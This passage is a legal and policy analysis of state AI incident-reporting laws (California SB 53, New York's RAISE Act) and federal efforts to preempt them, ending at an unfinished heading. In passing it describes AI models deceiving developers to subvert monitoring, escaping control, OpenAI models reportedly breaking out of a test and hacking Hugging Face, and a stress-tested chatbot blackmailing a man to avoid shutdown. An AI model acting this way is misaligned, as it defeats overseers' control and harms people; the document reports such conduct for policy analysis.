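# Federal preemption of state AI laws and the duty to report AI safety incidents

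## What California and New York require developers to report

In the United States, state law requires the few companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a government when something goes badly wrong with one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has a similar law. These laws cover some failures inside the company, during training, testing or in-house use, that outsiders would otherwise hear about only if the company chose to tell them. Since 2025 the Trump administration, much of the AI industry and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws, beginning with a proposed moratorium on enforcing them. If they succeed and no federal duty replaces the state ones, reporting internal failures to a government will become voluntary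 again. The states now require fairly little reporting of internal failures, which limits how much would be lost.

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Courts also find preemption without such a provision when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or when federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave states no room to regulate. Every form of preemption requires a valid federal law, made either by Congress or by a federal agency to which Congress has given authority over the subject. An executive order that only instructs federal officials does not displace a state statute, and neither does a threat to withhold grants, though either may pressure state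 lawmakers into backing down. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a federal provision preempts state law only if it regulates private actors, so Congress cannot simply tell state legislatures what to enact. A federal statute that does preempt may set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, according to the statute's text in the legal archive AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025). Its provisions are also severable, so if a federal law displaced only the incident reports, the other duties would still apply.

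### The four kinds of incident in SB 53

SB 53 binds "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Incident reporting falls on both groups. What they must report is a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

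1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

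A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

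The list does not exempt events just because they are internal. Catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But most internal events are not reportable because the list requires harm. If thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model off a company's servers and nobody is hurt, SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft to California, even if the thieves work for a foreign intelligence service. The same is true if a model escapes its developer's control for a week before staff shut it down. Property damage alone can make an event reportable only where a catastrophic risk has materialized. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, interprets that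 category as requiring harm on the catastrophic scale and objects that a government would hardly need a company's report to learn of such an event.

Deception, the remaining category, is the only one that can cover an internal event early, because it requires no injury. But an event must meet every one of the category's conditions. One is that the model deceives its developer; lying to a user or an outside firm is not enough. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to identify when it depends on what an AI agent "intended", and that an agent that gets around a restriction may just have used every available means of finishing its task.

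Then there is the carve-out for tests. If researchers build a test to see whether a model will switch off its monitoring, and it does, they have nothing to report. The carve-out is narrower than it sounds, though. It covers an evaluation designed to elicit *this* behavior, so a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of, say, hacking skill could still qualify. (The San Francisco news site Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. That is too broad: the exclusion qualifies deception and none of the other categories.)

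The condition that an incident show materially increased catastrophic risk is probably the hardest to meet, since an incident that did little damage falls far short of 50 deaths. The condition also makes the duty somewhat circular, because a company often cannot tell whether an incident shows greater risk until somebody has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports are meant to produce this information. A spokesperson for California's emergency agency defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the act does not aim to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. The worry about volume is reasonable, but the required report is so short that a wider trigger would add little work for developers.

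### Deadlines, internal-use summaries and secrecy

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

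Read literally, the 24-hour rule covers only incidents that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident and also pose an imminent risk. A loss of control that has not yet injured anyone does not meet that definition unless deception was also involved. Without deception, SB 53's incident rules would not require the developer to call the police, though it would have every reason to do so.

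Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer must file the same report but faces no civil penalty under that section for failing to.

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. For internal events, these summaries may well matter more than the incident reports, because an assessment can describe a worrying tendency before anything has gone wrong. However, the duty covers only assessments the company has made. The company must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses internal-use risk, but SB 53 sets no minimum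 standard for the assessment itself. Arnold and Llerena warn that this type of reporting duty, without minimum requirements for the assessments, rewards a company for assessing less or less rigorously.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has been injured yet.

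Very little of this reaches the public. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports are all exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, though CalMatters (2025) noted that those copies may be redacted. The clause permitting this does not mention internal-use summaries, which only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

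No count of filed reports appears to be public, and under these secrecy rules that doesn't show whether anyone has filed one. The best evidence comes from a hearing on August 10, 2026, after OpenAI models had broken out of an internal test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The January report should give the first official summary, if any reports have been filed.

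Pressure to widen the law followed. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to an August report (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and in November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). An order to agencies cannot change a statutory definition; only the Legislature can. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, but the review covers which models and developers the act applies to, not the four kinds of incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer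 as lead writer, treats the act as a way to generate evidence for later policy and lists getting enough information on serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

### How the harm requirement got into SB 53

The requirement of actual harm was a late addition. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter SB 1047 in 2024, and the new bill was narrowed further as it went through the legislature. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the September 11, 2025 hearing, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". One change limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that do actual harm. Others dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure while keeping the confidential summaries.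 The bill became broader in its catastrophic threshold, which fell from 100 deaths in an earlier analysis by the committee to 50 in the final version.

The act's whistleblower chapter keeps a slightly wider wording, which covers weight theft that causes property damage as well as theft that causes injury. This wording helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't require anyone to report.

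Anthropic was the only major frontier developer on the register of supporters, alongside AI safety groups, labor unions and the University of California. It told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its main argument was that without a legal duty, labs might come under growing pressure to cut back their own safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals.

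The registered opponents were trade and business groups, including Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless amended. The committee warned that some groups may not have had time to revise their positions after the last amendments. OpenAI is not on the list, although *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had opposed.

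The three conditional opponents wrote jointly, and some of their objections concerned reporting. They called the 15-day deadline inflexible because a company may not have all the facts by then, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They considered the quarterly internal-use summaries unnecessary and said that storing them on a state server would make them a target for hackers and foreign adversaries. The deadline objection looks weak because the final text requires a short statement, which the developer can amend later. The security objection is stronger, and the act addresses it by restricting access to the summaries, which is also why so few officials can use them.

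### New York's two definitions, and Illinois

The RAISE Act originally had a much wider reporting trigger. The bill that both houses of the New York legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "safety incident", which had to provide evidence of increased risk but did not have to injure anyone. An earlier print of the bill, S6953-A, on the New York State Senate's site, takes this approach and lists four kinds of event: a frontier model autonomously doing something other than at a user's request; theft, escape, inadvertent release or malicious use of its weights, or unauthorized access to them; the critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorized use of the model. Any of these was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.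 This wording does not exclude tests. The stolen weights and the runaway model from the examples above could both have qualified.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on terms that included rewriting it largely in California's language. Her own proposal was closer to California's law than the final terms were. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she wanted the 15-day deadline and reports only of incidents that had definitely happened, while legislative leaders held out for 72 hours and for reports whenever a developer reasonably believed an incident had happened. Hochul called the outcome a "unified benchmark" among leading tech states, in a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

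The amending bill, A. 9449, repealed and replaced the 2025 text. In the version published by the New York State Senate, the definition of a critical safety incident matches SB 53's in all four parts. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

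| | RAISE, draft S6953-A | RAISE, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft, nobody injured | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not reportable by itself | Not reportable by itself |
| Deadline | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
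| Who receives the report | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Cal OES |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

For internal events, the change in definition matters far more than the 72-hour deadline, because the deadline applies only to events the definition covers. The "reasonable belief" standard has some value in deception cases, where proof may take months. A New York developer with good grounds for suspicion has to report, while a California developer can argue that it has not yet "discovered" anything. New York also requires regular internal-use summaries and, unlike California, expressly lets its office share them with other government bodies. New York's first annual report is due from January 2028, a year later than California's.

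Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's and New York's laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### How a federal standard can stand in without preemption

Under section 22757.13(h) to (j) of SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require developers to report to California. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it will use the federal standard, it satisfies the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard.

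Following a designated federal standard gives a developer one set of reporting rules instead of two, which is close to what preemption would give it. But Cal OES decides whether the federal standard is good enough, and must withdraw the designation if that stops being true. A federal statute with a preemption clause, such as the pending FRONTIER Act, would take that decision away from the state. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal standard also violates California's act, so the state Attorney General can still sue a large developer. Even non-binding federal guidance could become binding on developers that opted in. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought California's clause might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard.

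Under this arrangement, California could end up enforcing a reporting duty without ever receiving the reports. New York copied the clause but, under the New York State Senate's text, a developer relying on a federal standard must send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. In both states the clause covers only incident reports, so developers would still owe the states periodic summaries of internal-use risk, however good the federal incident rules became.

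## The 2025 moratorium and the arguments for and against it

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. They proposed no federal duty to replace the state ones. SB 53 was still a bill at the time, and Governor Hochul did not sign the RAISE Act until December, so the moratorium would have stopped both reporting duties before any developer had to file a report.

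### How the House text would have treated incident reports

The text that the House passed, which Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces, barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". States could still enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce a law that passed all of these tests:

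- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and reporting in a way that helps adoption.
- It places no "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, or other requirement" on AI, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems with comparable functions.
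- Any fee or bond it charges is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

An incident-reporting duty like SB 53's fits the moratorium's exceptions poorly. Its purpose is to tell the government about dangers, which has little to do with speeding up adoption. States could streamline reporting procedures, but a law that creates a new report doesn't do that. Requiring a written incident report is also a documentation requirement on any ordinary reading, and if a court disagreed, the words "or other requirement" would probably cover it. The allowance for generally applicable law doesn't help, because SB 53 applies only to AI models above a computing threshold.

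California's lawyers could have argued that the duty falls on companies, not models. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that courts might apply unclear wording only to laws whose direct subject is AI, because courts presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law. That reading would have mattered a great deal for general statutes. Even a neutral consumer-protection act did not literally qualify for exemption, because a law had to pass every test, though Baker McKenzie's *U.S. House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee Proposes Ban* took an earlier version to exempt such laws. The narrow reading does not help SB 53, since frontier AI is its only subject.

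California's better argument rested on the words "entered into interstate commerce". House Republicans added them shortly before the vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. A model that a company has trained but never released has arguably not entered interstate commerce. On that reading, California could have kept requiring reports about the internal failures of unreleased models. A developer would have answered that it builds its models for a national market and may train them in another state. It's hard to say who would have won, and California's argument would have stopped applying once the company released the model.

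The exemption for criminal penalties was another late addition, made by the House Rules Committee, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. It would have given states a strange incentive to make failure to report a crime, because the ban would have covered a reporting duty backed by civil penalties, like SB 53's, but not the same duty backed by criminal penalties.

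The moratorium would have blocked only enforcement. California could still have passed SB 53, and developers could have chosen to comply, but the Attorney General could not have sued one that refused. Lawyers disagreed about whether Congress had the power to impose such a moratorium. *Murphy v. NCAA* requires a preemption provision to regulate private actors, and the moratorium's wording addressed the states. The provision could still have been valid, because the Supreme Court in *Murphy* accepted a similarly worded clause in the Airline Deregulation Act, which in substance gives airlines a right to do business free of certain state rules. But that act left federal rules in place for the industry, while the moratorium supplied none.

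### Senator Cruz's funding condition

The House passed H.R. 1 by 215 to 214 on May 22. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. The Senate's Byrd Rule restricts such bills to budgetary matters, and a ban on enforcing state laws does not obviously qualify. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, thought the provision "unlikely to make it".

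Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, gave the ban a budgetary purpose in his June 5 version by attaching it to BEAD, the federal broadband grant program. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) described the change as a switch from a direct prohibition to withholding broadband subsidies from states that regulate AI. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, read the plain text as still binding every state, including those that took no money.

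Later in June, Cruz renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and added $500 million in new BEAD money for AI infrastructure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* said that only states that took a share of the new money would have to suspend their AI rules, and called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". An even split would have given each state about $10 million. If the condition worked as the committee described, California could have turned down its share and enforced SB 53 in full.

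The text put far more than $10 million at stake, however. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, pointed to a new clause that let the Commerce Department withdraw grants from states that broke the pause, including grants from the $42.45 billion that the program had already committed. A state that accepted a few million dollars and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could lose its whole broadband allocation. Even a state that refused the new money would have to accept the pause to get its old grant back if the department withdrew it for some other reason, such as poor performance. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios (2025) that this was the most important part of the new text. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick weakened the case that the pause was "voluntary" when he wrote that the bill "ends the chaos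 of 50 different state laws", a remark that the Center for American Progress highlighted.

Bullock and Arnold also concluded that private companies could probably sue to enforce the pause, as airlines have done under the preemption clause that covers their industry. A developer facing a penalty for an unreported incident in a participating state could therefore have asked a court to block the case without waiting for the Commerce Department to act.

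### The Blackburn compromise and the 99–1 vote

By late June, Democrats and hardline Republicans had formed what The Texas Tribune (2025) called a rare alliance against the provision. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul asked the majority leader to remove it. According to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025), the Senate could strike it on the floor if four Republicans joined every Democrat.

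Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans wanted to protect AI laws that their own states had passed, and others objected to risking broadband grants. Cruz was partly responsible for the second objection, because he had to make the ban look like a spending measure to get past the Byrd Rule, which gave rural-state senators a reason unrelated to AI to oppose it. An article in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, argued that the measure would endanger broadband money in conservative states and still fail to rein in California.

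Blackburn, from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and recording artists. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a second commentary, also titled *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that this condition would probably defeat the exemption, because laws like the ELVIS Act target AI almost exclusively. R Street Institute defended the text in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that it simply named some of the generally applicable laws that the pause already spared.

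The compromise helped incident reporting only by shortening the moratorium. Its exemptions did not mention safety incidents, and a reporting duty that applies only to frontier AI developers almost by definition places a disproportionate burden on AI.

| Version | States it would have bound | Length | Effect on a duty like SB 53's |
|---|---|---|---|
| House text, May 22 | All | 10 years | Unenforceable, with a possible argument about unreleased models |
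| Cruz's first text, June 5 | Those taking BEAD money; all states, on the Center for American Progress reading | 10 years | Unenforceable in the states it bound |
| "Temporary pause", late June | Those taking new money, and perhaps others seeking to recover old grants | 10 years | Unenforceable in those states |
| Blackburn–Cruz text, June 29 | As in the previous version | 5 years | Unenforceable in those states |

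Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She told MeriTalk, in *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, that until Congress passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She objected more to the timing than to preemption itself, since the federal laws she named would also preempt state laws. She offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, with support from Democrat Maria Cantwell, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1.

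That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once he had lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The rest of the bill then passed 51–50 on Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, so Republican leaders had little room to lose votes over AI.

House Republican leaders returned to the idea in the autumn. By November 17 they were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress' *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption* (2025). Congress passed the bill in December without preemption.

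### The case for preemption

Supporters of the moratorium argued mostly about state AI laws in general, and their most common complaint was that these laws formed a patchwork. In a March submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI-related bills proposed in the states that year. The National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce made the same complaint in statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

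Most bills never become law, though. By late June 2025, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted a little over 75 AI-related measures that year, according to a count cited by Axios. State rules on incident reporting turned out to differ little, because California, New York and Illinois all ended up with the same definition of a critical safety incident. But the moratorium's supporters could not have counted on that in June 2025, when New York's legislature had just passed a much broader trigger for reporting than the one California would adopt.

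A related argument concerned interstate commerce. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno told Fortune. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, developed the idea more fully. It recommended that the federal government lead on AI models, because the market for them is national, and that states police harmful conduct within their borders. Under that division, incident reporting is a federal matter, since it concerns how a developer builds and runs a model. This is a good reason to prefer one federal duty to several state ones, but a much weaker reason to prefer no duty at all, as the moratorium offered.

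The firm was also one of the few supporters of preemption to mention reporting. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that some startups have no lawyer on staff, so navigating complex legal frameworks or reporting requirements is "a competitive threat". The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, likewise called the patchwork of state laws a barrier to entry. This argument is plausible for laws on hiring software or consumer disclosures, which reach thousands of small firms. It is weak against SB 53, which applies to companies that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations and can therefore afford a lawyer. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* reports that Meta told the White House that state rules would raise compliance costs. Laws like SB 53 do cover companies like Meta, but the short statement that SB 53 requires would be a tiny expense for Meta.

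Then there was China. Cruz's committee warned that America risked "ceding its dominance in the global AI race" unless Congress acted soon. OpenAI added that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden falls on one side of the race. That is true of any domestic regulation, and its weight depends on how much the regulation slows anyone down. A brief report after a rare event would slow a developer very little. For some incidents the race with China is a reason to want reports: if a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the federal government has an obvious interest in hearing about it. (SB 53 as enacted would require that report only if someone came to harm.)

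OpenAI came closest to proposing an alternative. Companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" to keep it informed about AI risks. In return, they would get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. Under a voluntary system, however, companies have the most reason to withhold their most embarrassing failures. The moratorium was weaker still, since it would have given companies relief from state rules without asking them to share anything. OpenAI later changed its position, and by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53.

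Many trade groups presented the pause as a way to give Congress time to act. The Consumer Technology Association said it would provide "the space to establish a rational, unified national framework". The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). But the pause would have lasted ten years, and the companies would have had little reason to bargain over federal rules while it protected them from state ones. Disagreement over preemption has repeatedly blocked federal privacy bills, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, even with a growing set of state laws putting pressure on Congress.

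### The case against the moratorium

State officials of both parties defended their states' police powers, the general authority to protect health and safety. In a letter quoted in the National Law Review, forty attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, called the House ban "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms". Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, and at least 260 state lawmakers also opposed the ban, according to Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum*.

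The best reply came from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, which argued that the pause would have left states with common-law remedies and their general laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and product recalls. A bank that used an algorithm to discriminate, for example, would still have been breaking civil rights law. This is a fair answer for many of the harms that worried the attorneys general, at least on a generous reading of the moratorium's text. It fails for incident reporting, because general laws mostly let a state or a victim act after someone has been hurt. They don't require an AI company to tell the state when a model has deceived its developers but injured nobody.

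Child safety probably did more than anything else to sink the compromise. A coalition of more than 130 organizations warned that the burden test would endanger the laws it was supposed to protect, in a statement that Cantwell circulated through the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Cruz's side answered that the pause spared technology-neutral laws, including those on child sexual abuse material. Many of the votes that saved SB 53's reporting duty therefore came from people worried about something other than failures inside AI labs, and a later bill that protected children and musicians more convincingly might not face the same opposition.

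Opponents also objected that Congress was blocking state laws without replacing them. The Center for American Progress called the moratorium "a great congressional inaction", and argued that in the early years of the internet Congress had often waited for concrete evidence of conflicting rules before acting. Supporters could reply that waiting allows conflicting rules to do harm before Congress acts. That reply is stronger for a field that already has many conflicting duties than for incident reporting, where no state duty was yet in force.

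Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument most relevant to early warning. In a June 2025 *New York Times* op-ed, he wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The op-ed opened with an Anthropic stress test in which a chatbot threatened to reveal a man's affair unless he dropped his plan to shut it down. According to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, Amodei considered voluntary testing and disclosure insufficient. He wanted a federal transparency standard, with state laws filling the gap until one existed.

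A transparency standard is broader than a duty to report incidents, and Amodei's opening example, the blackmail test, is a poor example of what such a duty would cover. Outsiders knew about the test because Anthropic had chosen to publish it. SB 53 as enacted would almost certainly not have required a report, since the threat arose in a stress test and hurt nobody. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason the test was "very contrived". The magazine also suspected Anthropic, as an incumbent, of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. A month later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) formally proposed a standard for use at federal, state or international level. The proposal covered only the largest developers and systems, which partly answered the magazine's suspicion.

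Mittelsteadt's stronger point was that 50 separate transparency laws would be a burden and could "actually make models less legible". Yet he considered national transparency rules "absolutely the way to go", so he and Amodei both wanted national rules but disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation of technology, thought Amodei had misdescribed the choice. He wrote that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency, so the real choice was between a "transparency-only federal floor" and intrusive state regimes with audits and liability. By September California's legislature had dropped independent audits from SB 53, which greatly weakened his objection to that bill. Congress was also not voting on a federal floor. H.R. 1 would have let developers decide, for up to ten years, which of their failures to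 report to a government.

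## What the White House and federal agencies can do without Congress

Three weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium from H.R. 1, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, dated July 23, 2025, which pursues part of the same aim through federal agencies. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

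### The Action Plan on incidents and on state laws

One section of the AI Action Plan covers AI incidents. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to account for AI in standards, response frameworks and the equipment of incident response teams. The section also calls for changes to the incident playbooks of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, so that agencies' security chiefs consult their AI chiefs when an incident involves an AI system. Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials would encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, the plan proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which Baker Botts' *President Releases America's AI Action Plan* lists among the plan's cybersecurity measures.

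None of this obliges a developer to report anything. The plan prepares the government to respond to AI failures it already knows about, such as one that disrupts a hospital or a power grid. If an unreleased model switches off its own monitoring inside a lab, CISA can't use its playbook until somebody tells it what happened. But a report achieves little if the agency that receives it has nobody who can act on it. The plan would therefore complement SB 53 quite well, but it can't replace it.

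The plan was less friendly to state law in its passages on deregulation. It told agencies with discretionary AI-related funding to consider a state's AI rules when awarding it, and to limit the funding where those rules might make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its duties under the Communications Act.

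The FCC raised that question in September 2025 in an inquiry into building wireline networks. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, relied on Section 253 of the act, which he said lets the commission step in when a state or local law prohibits the deployment of "modern infrastructure", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*. Twenty-three attorneys general replied that none of the state AI laws at issue was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, as Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* recounts. They are surely right about incident reports, since a company can still lay cable if it has to tell Cal OES that a model has deceived its engineers.

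### Executive Order 14365: lawsuits and a list of "onerous" laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It calls for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs officials to act against the most onerous state laws until one exists.

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, answered four days later that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state AI regulation. That is correct, but the order does not claim such a power. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, had made the same point about a leaked draft with the same main provisions. The important question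 is whether the officials named in the order have the power to carry out its instructions.

The Attorney General was instructed to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department did so in January 2026. The department is not known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In November, it set up a second task force, which coordinates its enforcement work on the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

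The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. Under the order, the list must include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution. The second category seems aimed at laws like SB 53, and the law firm Butzel, in *Department of Commerce Report on State Artificial Intelligence Laws*, expected the review to cover developers' reporting obligations. Commerce may also list any other law that it considers onerous and in conflict with the order's policy of minimal burden, so it could list a reporting law without finding any constitutional defect.

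The list was due on March 11, 2026. Commerce still had not published it six weeks later, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and no list is known to have been published since. Commerce has therefore not formally labeled either SB 53 or the RAISE Act onerous. The delay also matters because two other parts of the order depend on the list.

### The broadband money

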